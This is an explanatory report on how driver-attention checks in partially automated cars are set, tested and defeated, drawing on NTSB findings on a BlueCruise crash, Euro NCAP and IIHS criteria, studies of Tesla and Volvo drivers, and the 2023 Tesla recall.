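Without the saved picture, investigators would have had five seconds of data showing an attentive driver and little reason to doubt it. Carmakers have weighed the benefit of saving pictures against drivers' privacy in different ways. GM TechLink told owners of the 2018 CT6 that its attention system did not record pictures, sound or video, so the system would have left no image of a phone after a similar crash.

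Ford's camera module saves a picture and a few seconds of gaze data only after a crash, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking. Ford also wirelessly collects some information from a random sample of cars, including whether the driver's eyes are on the road and when alerts occur. Drivers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can opt out later and keep using it. Saving pictures only after these events seems a reasonable compromise, because it preserves evidence of a crash without storing a video of every trip. But the NTSB needed help from Ford and the camera system's supplier to decrypt the data.

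### Eyes on the road without a response

Even a camera that could recognise every phone and correctly identify every glance at the road would not show whether the driver had noticed a hazard. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The clips were much briefer than a careful look at the road, so the result applies best to drivers who glance up for a moment and then look away.

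Drivers also need time to recover after looking at something inside the car. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, also cited by the NTSB, a hazard appeared after the driver had looked back at the road, leaving about two and a half seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. At 72 mph, a car travels about 53 feet in that extra half-second. A gaze camera would have classed both groups as looking at the road from the moment their eyes returned to it. The participants were driving manually, so drivers who have left the steering to the car may well be slower.

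Even a long, steady look may not be enough to prevent a crash. In the test-track study *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues found that 28% of drivers crashed into an object they were looking at. These drivers expected the automation to deal with the object, and a perfect gaze camera would have rated them attentive until impact.

A webcam pointed at a programmer supervising a software agent would have the same limitation. It could show that the programmer was looking at the approval prompt, but not whether they had realised the command would erase the live database.

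Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must take an active part. Better gaze tracking does neither, but it can catch the many drivers who aren't looking at the road.

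## Setting the timer, the reset rule and the penalties

Even with a camera that tracked the driver's gaze perfectly, a carmaker would still have to decide how long the driver may look away before getting a reminder, how long a look back at the road must last to reset the timer, how quickly the warnings get stronger, and what a driver loses by needing them repeatedly. Every periodic attention check has these four settings, including one that only counts clicks on an "approve" button. In the San Antonio crash, a weak reset rule made the other three almost irrelevant.

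### The four settings on a Ford

The time before the first reminder is the longest lapse the designer will allow. In a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, the reminder comes after the driver has looked away continuously for five seconds. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the car in San Antonio, a car travels about 550 feet (167 metres) in that time. A shorter time catches more lapses but also interrupts more drivers who are only checking a blind spot or reading a dial.

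The reset rule on the same car is lenient. According to the NTSB, the five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects a look towards the windshield, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. A driver could spend 96% of a journey looking away from the road without an alert, by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2. Ford requires a longer look only if the driver was looking far from the road, such as at the floor, at the time of the alert, and it told investigators that this is unusual.

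When a driver looks at the instruments, Ford's system shows a message there and adds a chime three seconds later. A driver looking anywhere else off the road gets both at once. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane markings.

The last setting is the penalty for repeated failure. A system can count alerts over one drive and impose a lockout, or count them across drives, as Tesla does with its strikes and suspensions. Escalating warnings cannot replace a count, because they escalate only while the driver ignores them, so a driver who glances up at every first alert never reaches the second stage, no matter how often this happens.

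### The last half-minute in San Antonio

The Ford's driver was on his way to Houston and following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car gave him two alerts in the last half-minute, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each with a message and a chime. Each alert meant he had looked away for at least five seconds. The records show no stronger alert after either one, so he presumably looked up both times.

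The second alert came when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead, early enough to be useful. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been clearly visible for about four seconds, from 1,300 feet away. The Chevrolet ahead may have swerved around it just before the alert, while the Ford's driver was still looking down. The Ford's driver later told police that he believed a vehicle had been stopped in the lane but that he had not seen it clearly.

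The camera's module saved only the last five seconds. The NTSB's analysis lists six glances in that time, and the table compares Ford's timer with a simple running total of time spent looking away.

| Where the driver looked | Length of glance | Ford's timer at the end of it | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
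| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The first glance may have begun before the recording did, so its timer value is a minimum. The NTSB's factual summary differs from this list, giving the driver's total time looking at the road as 0.4 seconds or less. By either account, he barely looked at the road, and the car gave no alert.

Cutting Ford's limit from five seconds to two would not, on its own, have triggered a warning, because the longest full glance in the recording lasted 1.6 seconds. All three glances at the screen were also shorter than the two-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for in-car devices. A check that judges each glance separately would therefore not have flagged a driver who was looking away 80% of the time.

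The NTSB blamed the timer's failure, the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the middle lane. The agency never learned why the Honda had stopped, but its driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the Texas limit.

### Adding up the glances

Euro NCAP has a rule for this pattern. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn the driver after one look away of more than three seconds, and also after short looks away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. One way to write the second rule is to let *g*(*s*) equal 1 when the driver is looking away at time *s* and 0 otherwise. The running total at time *t* is then

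$$A(t) = \int_{\max(t-30,\;r)}^{t} g(s)\,ds$$

where *r* is the end of the driver's most recent two-second look at the road. The car gives a warning when *A* reaches 10 seconds.

The San Antonio driver looked away for four of the last five seconds, which added to this total, and none of his looks at the road was long enough to reset it. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit. It apparently added those four seconds to two longer looks away, one before each alert, of five to eight seconds each.

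That estimate is probably a little high, because an alert comes at the end of a long look away. The first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, so only about one second of the look that triggered it falls within the last 30 seconds. Within that period, the records show 10 to 13 seconds of looking away, which is at or just over the limit. They do not show where he was looking for most of the remaining time.

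Whether Euro NCAP's rule would have caught him depends on those missing seconds. If he had only glanced up since before the first alert, his total would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert, when the Honda was still 880 feet away. A carmaker could then have kept the warning going until he had watched the road for two full seconds. But if he did look at the road for two seconds after the second alert, his total went back to zero and the last five seconds would not have triggered a warning. In that case he had two seconds to see the Honda and did not react, which no reset rule can fix.

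The two-second reset also protects careful drivers. A driver in heavy traffic might repeatedly watch the road for 2.5 seconds and then check a side mirror for 1.5, which adds up to about 11 seconds of looking away in 30 seconds. Without a reset, the car would warn this driver, who is driving well. With the reset, each 2.5-second look at the road clears the total, while the San Antonio driver's 0.4-second glances would be too short to clear it.

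### What Europe requires and what the IIHS tests

The European Union has required new models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction during both manual and partly automated driving. Euro NCAP's requirements are voluntary, but carmakers must meet them to earn the top rating. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, so the closest equivalent there is a rating from the IIHS.

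IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes how the institute times a car's warnings. On a straight road in daylight, a test driver switches on the automation, looks down at the centre of the steering wheel and holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. A colleague in the passenger seat watches the road. The driver keeps looking down until the car slows, the steering switches off or 35 seconds pass. The institute runs the test three times and scores the worst result.

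To earn a "good" rating for attention reminders, the car must warn the driver in two ways, such as a message and a chime, within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds it must add a third kind of warning or start to slow down. The limits for "acceptable" are 15 and 30 seconds.

| | 2022 Mustang Mach-E | Euro NCAP's top ratings | "Good" reminders at the IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning after one long look away | 5 s | 3 s | 10 s |
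| Warning after repeated short glances | None | 10 s in any 30 s | Not tested |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s | Not tested |

The IIHS grades the penalties separately. The car must begin to slow within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. At 74.7 mph, a car covers almost three-quarters of a mile in 35 seconds, so this deadline comes much too late for someone reading a map. It is for drivers who have collapsed or are deliberately ignoring the warnings.

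Under the lockout rule, the car must keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over, because a driver who has ignored half a minute of alarms may be unable to drive. Restarting the car ends the lockout, so a driver determined to keep using the automation can pull over and do that. The penalty is mainly an inconvenience, though that may be enough to deter a driver in a hurry.

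### Fourteen systems, none of them good

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covered 14 systems from nine carmakers and rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The best, Lexus Teammate, gave a message and a sound after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. One Nissan system gave its first warnings after about 6 seconds but did not pulse the brakes until about 21, just too late for a "good" rating. Seven systems did not give two kinds of warning within 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action at all.

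The IIHS ratings for Lexus and for four better-known systems show how uneven the designs were.

| System and car | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate, LS | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise, GMC Sierra | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise, Mustang Mach-E | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
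| Tesla Autopilot, Model 3 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist, S90 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

Super Cruise was the only one of the 14 systems to meet every emergency requirement, including the lockout, but it did badly on driver monitoring. BlueCruise's results were nearly the opposite.

The IIHS adds up penalty points across seven categories and rates a system poor overall if the total is 50 or more. BlueCruise's ratings add up to 73 points, 50 of them for safety features, a category that includes whether a driver can use the automation with emergency braking switched off. Without those 50 points, BlueCruise would have been rated acceptable, so its poor rating is not evidence that the IIHS had found the weakness in its timer.

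BlueCruise earned a "good" rating for attention reminders less than three weeks after the San Antonio crash. The rating was correct for what the IIHS had tested, one long look away. But the San Antonio driver kept looking up, and a buyer who relied on the rating could not have known that looking up for a fifth of a second was enough to restart the timer.

These ratings are also getting old. The rated Tesla software predates the company's December 2023 recall, and the IIHS expected carmakers to improve their systems rapidly. But the IIHS ratings table still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026, and its news releases from May to October 2026 announced no new ratings.

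### What strictness costs

Stricter settings produce more false alarms, and because inattention is rare, even an accurate system can produce many. Suppose a system checks the driver every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, and the driver is inattentive 1% of the time. If the system catches 90% of the lapses and wrongly flags 1% of the attentive moments, it will give about six correct alerts and seven false ones an hour. More than half of the alerts would be wrong, which is similar to the share of false alerts among the torque warnings that the Tesla volunteers received.

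Drivers seem willing to accept monitoring in principle. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports a survey of more than 1,000 drivers across the United States. A majority said they would be comfortable with sensors in the steering wheel, a camera watching their hands, or a camera tracking where they look. Those most comfortable with monitoring tended to say they would feel safer if the car checked that they were using the automation properly. The survey's main designer, Alexandra Mueller, thinks explaining this purpose could ease worries about privacy.

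More of the drivers preferred automatic steering that required their hands on the wheel than preferred a hands-free version. Among people who wanted automatic steering, about two-thirds of those who preferred the hands-on version, or had no preference, said they would buy a car with hands-on steering, but fewer than half would buy one with hands-free steering. Of the drivers who preferred hands-free steering, over three-quarters would buy either version. This group was also the most accepting of monitoring, although some said they looked forward to doing other things at the wheel. A carmaker can't assume that a customer who agrees to a camera also intends to watch the road.

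The survey is weak evidence about strict timers, because agreeing to a camera is easy and the published results do not cover how drivers react to repeated false alarms or how many would switch the automation off to escape them. Carmakers' fear of annoying customers is reasonable, but their case would be more persuasive with figures on how many drivers stop using a system after its alerts become stricter.

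A driver who turns off partial automation in irritation loses some comfort but probably no safety, since partial automation has no proven safety benefit. Ford may lose money, because hands-free BlueCruise requires a subscription. However, a driver who turns off BlueCruise also loses Ford's gaze alerts, which work only while it is on. Under the European rules, the warnings continue during manual driving.

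A carmaker could also use a stricter timer only where the danger is greater. BlueCruise did not shorten its timer in the work zone where the Philadelphia crash happened, and the NTSB criticised its failure to adapt. A system that knows the car's speed and has a detailed map could allow longer glances in slow traffic and shorter ones at 75 mph. But drivers would find it harder to predict when an alert was coming, and might mistake a change in the timer for a fault.

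### The NTSB's recommendations in 2026

In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to make them compulsory. SAE never replied to the NTSB, and NHTSA reported that SAE showed little interest. NHTSA continued its own research and presented some early results in November 2025. The NTSB then replaced the old recommendations with more specific ones.

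In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to set three requirements for driver monitoring in every new car capable of partial automation. The system must warn about short glances that add up over a longer period. It must distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it. It must also give both its first and later alerts in more than one form, at intervals that "minimize eyes-off-road duration". In a separate letter, the NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes to its new cars. The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect drivers impaired by alcohol.

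None of these recommendations gives a number. NHTSA can therefore use its own research, but the hardest question is still how long a driver may look away before an alarm sounds. Aiming to minimise time spent looking away doesn't answer it, because the surest way to do that is to sound an alarm at every glance. Euro NCAP's limits of 3 seconds, 10 seconds and 2 seconds are at least specific enough to test and criticise.

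The NTSB has also asked NHTSA for cars to record driver alerts and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes, which would make it easier to find out whether a chosen limit works. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an online forum. A company that learns about crashes this way is unlikely to notice that its timer is badly set.

The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on automation that keeps drivers involved by design, because it does not expect better alerts to be enough. It considers this a stronger approach than detecting inattention afterwards. For example, if the driver can easily share the steering, the car holds its lane a little less precisely, and drivers rely on it less because they can feel this. This only helps in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it would not have helped the driver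 in San Antonio.

A longer reset would have been a simpler change. Ford's camera already recorded every glance that a cumulative limit would need, so Ford could probably have added such a limit in software. But the NTSB's recommendation to Ford covers only new vehicles, not the Mach-Es already on the road.

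## How drivers satisfy or defeat the checks without paying attention

Drivers who don't watch the road despite attention checks fall into three rough groups. Some learn when the reminder comes, answer it in time, and go back to their phones. Some fool the sensor, so the car gives no reminder. Others stop watching because they believe the car can manage, and may not care whether they pass the check. A designer needs to know which behaviour is occurring, because a remedy for one may not affect the others. Detecting weights attached to the steering wheel, for example, doesn't stop a driver who answers every reminder by hand from looking away between reminders.

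### Learning the timer

The clearest evidence that drivers learn a check's timing comes from a month-long study of 14 new Autopilot users. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) tracked how these drivers responded to the torque check from week to week. The paper was published in *Transportation Research Part F* in May 2025.

The drivers had a 30-minute lesson in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, then used the Tesla as their own. Cameras recorded the driver, the central screen and the road. Annotators labelled where the drivers looked and what their hands were doing, from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after.

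Each reminder began silently, with a small icon, a line of text and a flashing blue light on the central touchscreen. If the driver did nothing, the car usually waited about 15 seconds before adding a tone. It then gave a double tone, and finally a continuous one as it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Of the 3,858 reminders, 72 escalated past the silent stage, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

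| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders cleared at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalations, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The rates per 1,000 miles are estimates that allow for differences between drivers. Reminders rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%, so the number of escalations per reminder in week 4, as a fraction of the number in week 1, was

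$$\frac{1 - 0.64}{1 + 0.26} \approx 0.29$$

By the end of the month, a reminder was about 71% less likely to escalate. The raw counts show a fall of about 82%, from 38 escalations in 831 reminders to 9 in 1,113, but they give more weight to the drivers who had the most reminders.

Escalations per reminder, the average length of a reminder, and lockouts all improved among these drivers. A Tesla engineer who saw only those three measures would probably conclude that the drivers had learned to pay attention.

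Drivers answered the reminders more reliably over time, but the video recordings show them also doing more of what the reminders were meant to prevent. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time around ordinary reminders that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, as did the share spent looking down or over the shoulder.

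The 26% rise in reminders may understate the change. In week 1, only about 20% of reminders began with both hands off the wheel, but by week 4 the share was 57%. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply that reminders to drivers who had let go rose from about 50 per 1,000 miles to nearly 190. Reminders to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel fell over the same period, which hid much of the increase. These estimates are rough because the annotators could not see the hands in about a fifth of cases.

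Drivers also put a hand on the wheel no faster in the last week than in the first, taking about 2.8 seconds in both. But by week 4 they let go about a second sooner once the reminder ended.

The reminders also did little to make drivers watch the road. Before an ordinary reminder, drivers spent 77% of their time looking at the road, mirrors or windows. While the silent message was on the central touchscreen, this fell to 56% for a few seconds because drivers looked at the screen. Afterwards it returned to 74%.

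Reminders were still more likely to escalate when drivers spent more of their time on other activities, and less likely when they had both hands on the wheel. But that analysis included only 30 escalations, so a carmaker would be unwise to judge individual drivers by whether their reminders escalate.

### The drivers who were locked out

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, then two, then one. The decline mostly reflects the behavior of one driver, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so it is limited evidence that the penalty taught drivers in general to avoid it. Mueller and colleagues argue that drivers who use the technology properly would never notice the penalty, while a few high-risk drivers evidently need it.

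That seems right, although some drivers who were locked out had not let go of the wheel. Annotators could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those the driver was already touching the wheel when the first reminder appeared. The sensor had probably missed a resting hand. But the drivers then failed to respond to the message and the tones that followed, so even a false alarm was a reasonable test of their attention.

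Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds. They may not have seen the message or understood what it meant. A driver who thinks the system has malfunctioned can't learn much from a penalty, so the car should explain what the driver did to lose access.

### The same drivers with and without Pilot Assist

The Tesla study analysed only the moments around Autopilot's reminders and did not compare them with manual driving, so it can't show whether the automation itself made the drivers more distracted. A companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), comes closer because it filmed the same people driving with and without the system. Its 29 drivers, all in the Boston area, each used a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and could choose whether to use Pilot Assist. Like Autopilot at the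 time, Pilot Assist checked attention through steering-wheel torque.

Volvo's dealer updated the cars' software twice during the research, which split the drivers into three groups. The first ten drove before either update. The next ten drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering working in more places, and the last nine drove after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel warnings more noticeable. The table gives the share of highway time that each group spent eating, grooming, handling a phone, using the car's controls or doing something similar.

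| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After the steering update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first two groups seem to have been careful with Pilot Assist at first and then relaxed. From the start, the third group was distracted for about a third of the time it used the system.

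The middle group is the most useful for judging a hands check. In the second half of the month, its drivers spent 24% of their Pilot Assist time on things like eating and grooming, but they always had at least one hand on the wheel, so even a perfect hand sensor would have detected no problem.

Over the whole month, only the third group was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, so IIHS oversimplified when it reported that all three groups were. Weighted by hours, the first group was distracted for about 11% of its time with the system and 14% without, and the second for about 11% and 12%. For these two groups, the evidence of a problem is the change between the first half of the month and the second.

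That change is also based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the middle group used Pilot Assist on highways for a total of 0.6 hours, so its 24.7% comes to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Small amounts of driving can produce large ratios. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an earlier report on the first ten drivers, found that they were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month. In the later paper, the first group's hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, which is less than four minutes of its hour of driving in the second half.

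The third group used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, which makes its figures more reliable, but it differed from the others in more than its software. For this group, the researchers recruited people who did a lot of highway driving, and the training emphasized the system's benefits more. These differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of the more conspicuous warnings.

Comparing drivers with themselves removes differences in age and temperament, but not differences in the road or the driver's plans. A driver might turn on Pilot Assist because the road is empty, or because they want to answer a message. In the second case, the distraction would have led to the use of automation rather than resulted from it.

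Another comparison suggests that automatic steering did affect distraction. The Volvos also had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver. When using only cruise control, the third group was distracted for 18% to 19% of the time, about the same as in manual driving during the second half of the month. Drivers also choose when to use cruise control, so the larger increase with Pilot Assist is harder to attribute to easy roads alone.

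### Fooling the sensor

A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel doesn't have to give even the occasional response that reminders require.

Companies have sold products that help drivers get around the checks. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) announced that the agency had sent a cease-and-desist letter to the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, which was marketed as a "nag reduction device" for Teslas. The agency gave the company ten days to respond and to certify that it had stopped selling the product in the United States. Such accessories count as motor vehicle equipment, which NHTSA regulates. Heidi King, the agency's deputy administrator, warned that the device could endanger other road users as well as the Tesla's occupants.

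Acting against sellers makes defeat devices harder to buy, but a driver can still improvise one. Carmakers can do more by looking for signals that a person would not produce. For example, the force from a hand varies as the driver shifts and breathes, while the force from a fixed weight should be steadier. Any such test will sometimes wrongly flag a driver who is holding still, so it makes more sense for the car to ask for another kind of response than to impose an immediate lockout.

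Defeat devices also make the car's data misleading. A driver with a weight on the wheel triggers few reminders and no escalations, so the car's records may look like those of an ideal driver, and a carmaker that counts only warnings can't tell the two drivers apart.

Cameras are harder to fool with a weight, but drivers can block their view. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from the office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, cites an NBC News investigation in which some Tesla drivers claimed to have evaded the cabin camera by obscuring their eyes or the lens. Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA whether it had tested the camera under those conditions.

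A blocked camera is at least easy to detect, since the software can no longer find a face or a pair of eyes. If the car then falls back on measuring steering-wheel torque, as Tesla's has done, the driver benefits from blocking the camera because torque is a weaker check. Super Cruise removes that advantage by turning the automation off. The software can't distinguish a driver who wears sunglasses to fool it from one who wears them because the sun is low, but in both cases it can't see whether the driver is watching, so the car can refuse to steer whatever the driver's reason.

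The IIHS safeguard tests include trials with the camera covered and with the driver's face obscured. None of the 14 systems in the 2024 ratings met all the driver-monitoring requirements, though Ford's came close.

Drivers who try to defeat the checks appear to be a minority. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a survey of 604 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Some found the safeguards annoying and tried to get around them, but most found them helpful and felt safer with them. Survey respondents may be reluctant to admit to cheating, so the true share could be higher.

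### Trusting the car to manage

In the same survey, owners said whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, although none of the cars were. Their answers varied widely between systems (IIHS, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022).

| System | Comfortable treating it as self-driving | Hands-free | Has a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
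| GM Super Cruise | 53% | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% | No | Yes |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% | No | No |

Drivers who think nothing needs watching have no reason to cheat. They may look up for the camera or nudge the wheel as a formality. Some respondents had to take over suddenly while doing something they should not have been doing.

The survey can't establish that strict checks make drivers overconfident, even though the two systems with lockouts in the table had the most trusting owners. Super Cruise's advertisements showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and a hands-free system probably seems more capable than one that requires hands on the wheel. GM may also have needed a stricter check because its system was hands-free. The owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under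 35, and both groups were mostly male, whereas ProPILOT owners were about evenly split.

About 40% of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users reported that their system had switched off and would not restart. Some of them had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout, so the figure doesn't measure how many were locked out. A substantial share of ProPILOT users had never received an attention reminder. They may have been attentive, or the system's checks may have been easy to satisfy.

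In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers reported doing more things unrelated to driving as they gained experience with partial automation. The researchers were surprised that drivers' trust in the automation did not appear to influence their attention. If that is right, correcting owners' beliefs would not be enough, because some people drift into other activities through habit or boredom even when they know they should watch the road.

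### Forty-three videos of sleeping drivers

The NBC News investigation identified 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about the investigation that September. Tesla and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

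NBC's 43 cases are those that somebody filmed, posted online and described in a way that reporters could find. They can't be turned into a rate because there is no matching count of trips on which the driver stayed awake. If only one sleeping driver in a thousand ends up in such a video, the true number is about 43,000. If half the videos are jokes, NBC found 21 or 22 real cases. A rise in videos from one year to the next could mean more sleeping drivers, more Teslas or more people filming them.

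Some of the videos of sleeping drivers may well be pranks. After a man filmed a Tesla driver slumped over on the Massachusetts Turnpike, Tesla told CBS News that such videos "appear to be dangerous pranks or hoaxes". InsideEVs described another video in which a woman using Full Self-Driving looked asleep to viewers, but she replied that her eyes were open. Tesla had an obvious interest in doubting the videos, but a short clip rarely shows whether the driver was asleep.

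Even a genuine video may not show which version of the software was running, whether the driver had blocked the camera, or whether an alarm sounded a few seconds after filming stopped. Tesla's records could show this, and Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA what data it had requested from Tesla.

His letter also raised a problem with Tesla's messages. After a 2025 software update, some drivers reportedly saw "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving). The system needs a supervisor who is awake, and people grow sleepier when they supervise a car than when they drive it. Tesla could argue that a drowsy driver is safer with the car steering than without, but a suggestion to stop and rest would not depend on a drowsy person to supervise the car.

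### Do drivers cancel out the benefit of a check?

A common objection to safety measures is that people take more risks when they feel safer, which cancels some or all of the benefit. For attention checks, this would mean that drivers look away more *because* they expect the car to remind them. The Tesla drivers' behaviour fits this, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that they grew used to the automation and would have looked away even more without reminders.

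To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same drivers the same automation with and without the check, preferably in random order. None of the studies described here did so.

| Evidence | What it compares | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo study, Reagan and colleagues | The same drivers with and without automation | Whether the check, the road or the driver's plans made the difference |
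| Tesla study, Mueller and colleagues | The same drivers from week to week, always with automation and a check | What they would have done without the check |
| Owner survey, IIHS | Owners of different systems | Whether the system or the kind of person who buys it explains the answers |
| Sleeping-driver videos | Nothing | How often it happens |

The Volvo study is therefore the best evidence that drivers may offset the benefit of automation, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they offset the benefit of a check. More surveys would not provide that evidence, because people choose which car to buy, and differences between systems may reflect their owners rather than their checks. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* drew on 1,260 owners of Ford, Nissan, GM and Tesla systems, but a larger sample makes each average more precise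 without removing that problem.

More distraction does not necessarily mean more danger. A driver eating a sandwich while the car steers may be safer than one eating while steering with a knee. In the second half of the Volvo study, the third group was distracted for 33.7% of its time with Pilot Assist and 18.7% of its time without it. If only distracted moments were dangerous, Pilot Assist would have had to make each one about 45% less dangerous to keep the overall danger the same. The researchers did not measure whether it did. Drivers may also choose safer moments to use automation, since those in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety research were less likely to report using it when the road was risky.

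For the Tesla drivers, multiplying the rate of warnings by their average length gives an estimate of about 16 minutes of warnings per 1,000 miles in week 1 and a little over 17 in week 4. Warnings became more frequent but shorter, so the total hardly changed. This could still be an improvement, because the risk of a crash rises with the length of a lapse. But that depends on what the drivers did between warnings, and the researchers did not analyse the rest of each trip.

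Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, told IIHS that escalating reminders that combine sight and sound are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but that carmakers need better safeguards to turn that change into attentive driving. "Very effective" may be slightly too strong for a study of 14 people with no comparison group. Still, the drivers let far fewer reminders reach the later stages, which is hard to explain if the escalation made no difference to them.

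If drivers learn to do whatever satisfies a check, the designer should require something closer to watching the road. Mueller and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, starting reminders earlier, escalating them faster, and adapting both to the driver's recent record, including the number of reminders and what the driver did after each one. On the cars in their study, a driver who let go of the wheel a second after clearing a reminder could do this repeatedly without reaching the tone. Under an adaptive rule, each quick return to the phone would bring the next warning sooner.

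## Testing whether stricter checks prevent crashes: the 2023 Tesla recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads, and sent them a software update to make Autopilot's attention checks stricter. Changing so many cars should have been a good opportunity to learn whether stricter checks prevent crashes. Three years later there is still no public answer, partly because nobody outside Tesla has the necessary data.

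### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The recall resulted from an investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021, after eleven reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles. In June 2022, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22002). By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

They set aside 489 of these, usually because another driver was at fault, there was too little data or Autopilot was irrelevant. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the 489 also included 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving.

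The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed without steering to stay in its lane.

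The frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, provide the most evidence about driver attention. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these crashes to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It estimated that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 (54%), and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59.

Five seconds is normally enough time to stop. A car travelling at speed *v* whose driver takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of

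$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car traveling at 70 mph needs about 390 feet to stop if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 0.7 g. At that speed the car covers about 510 feet in five seconds, so even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react could just about stop within that distance.

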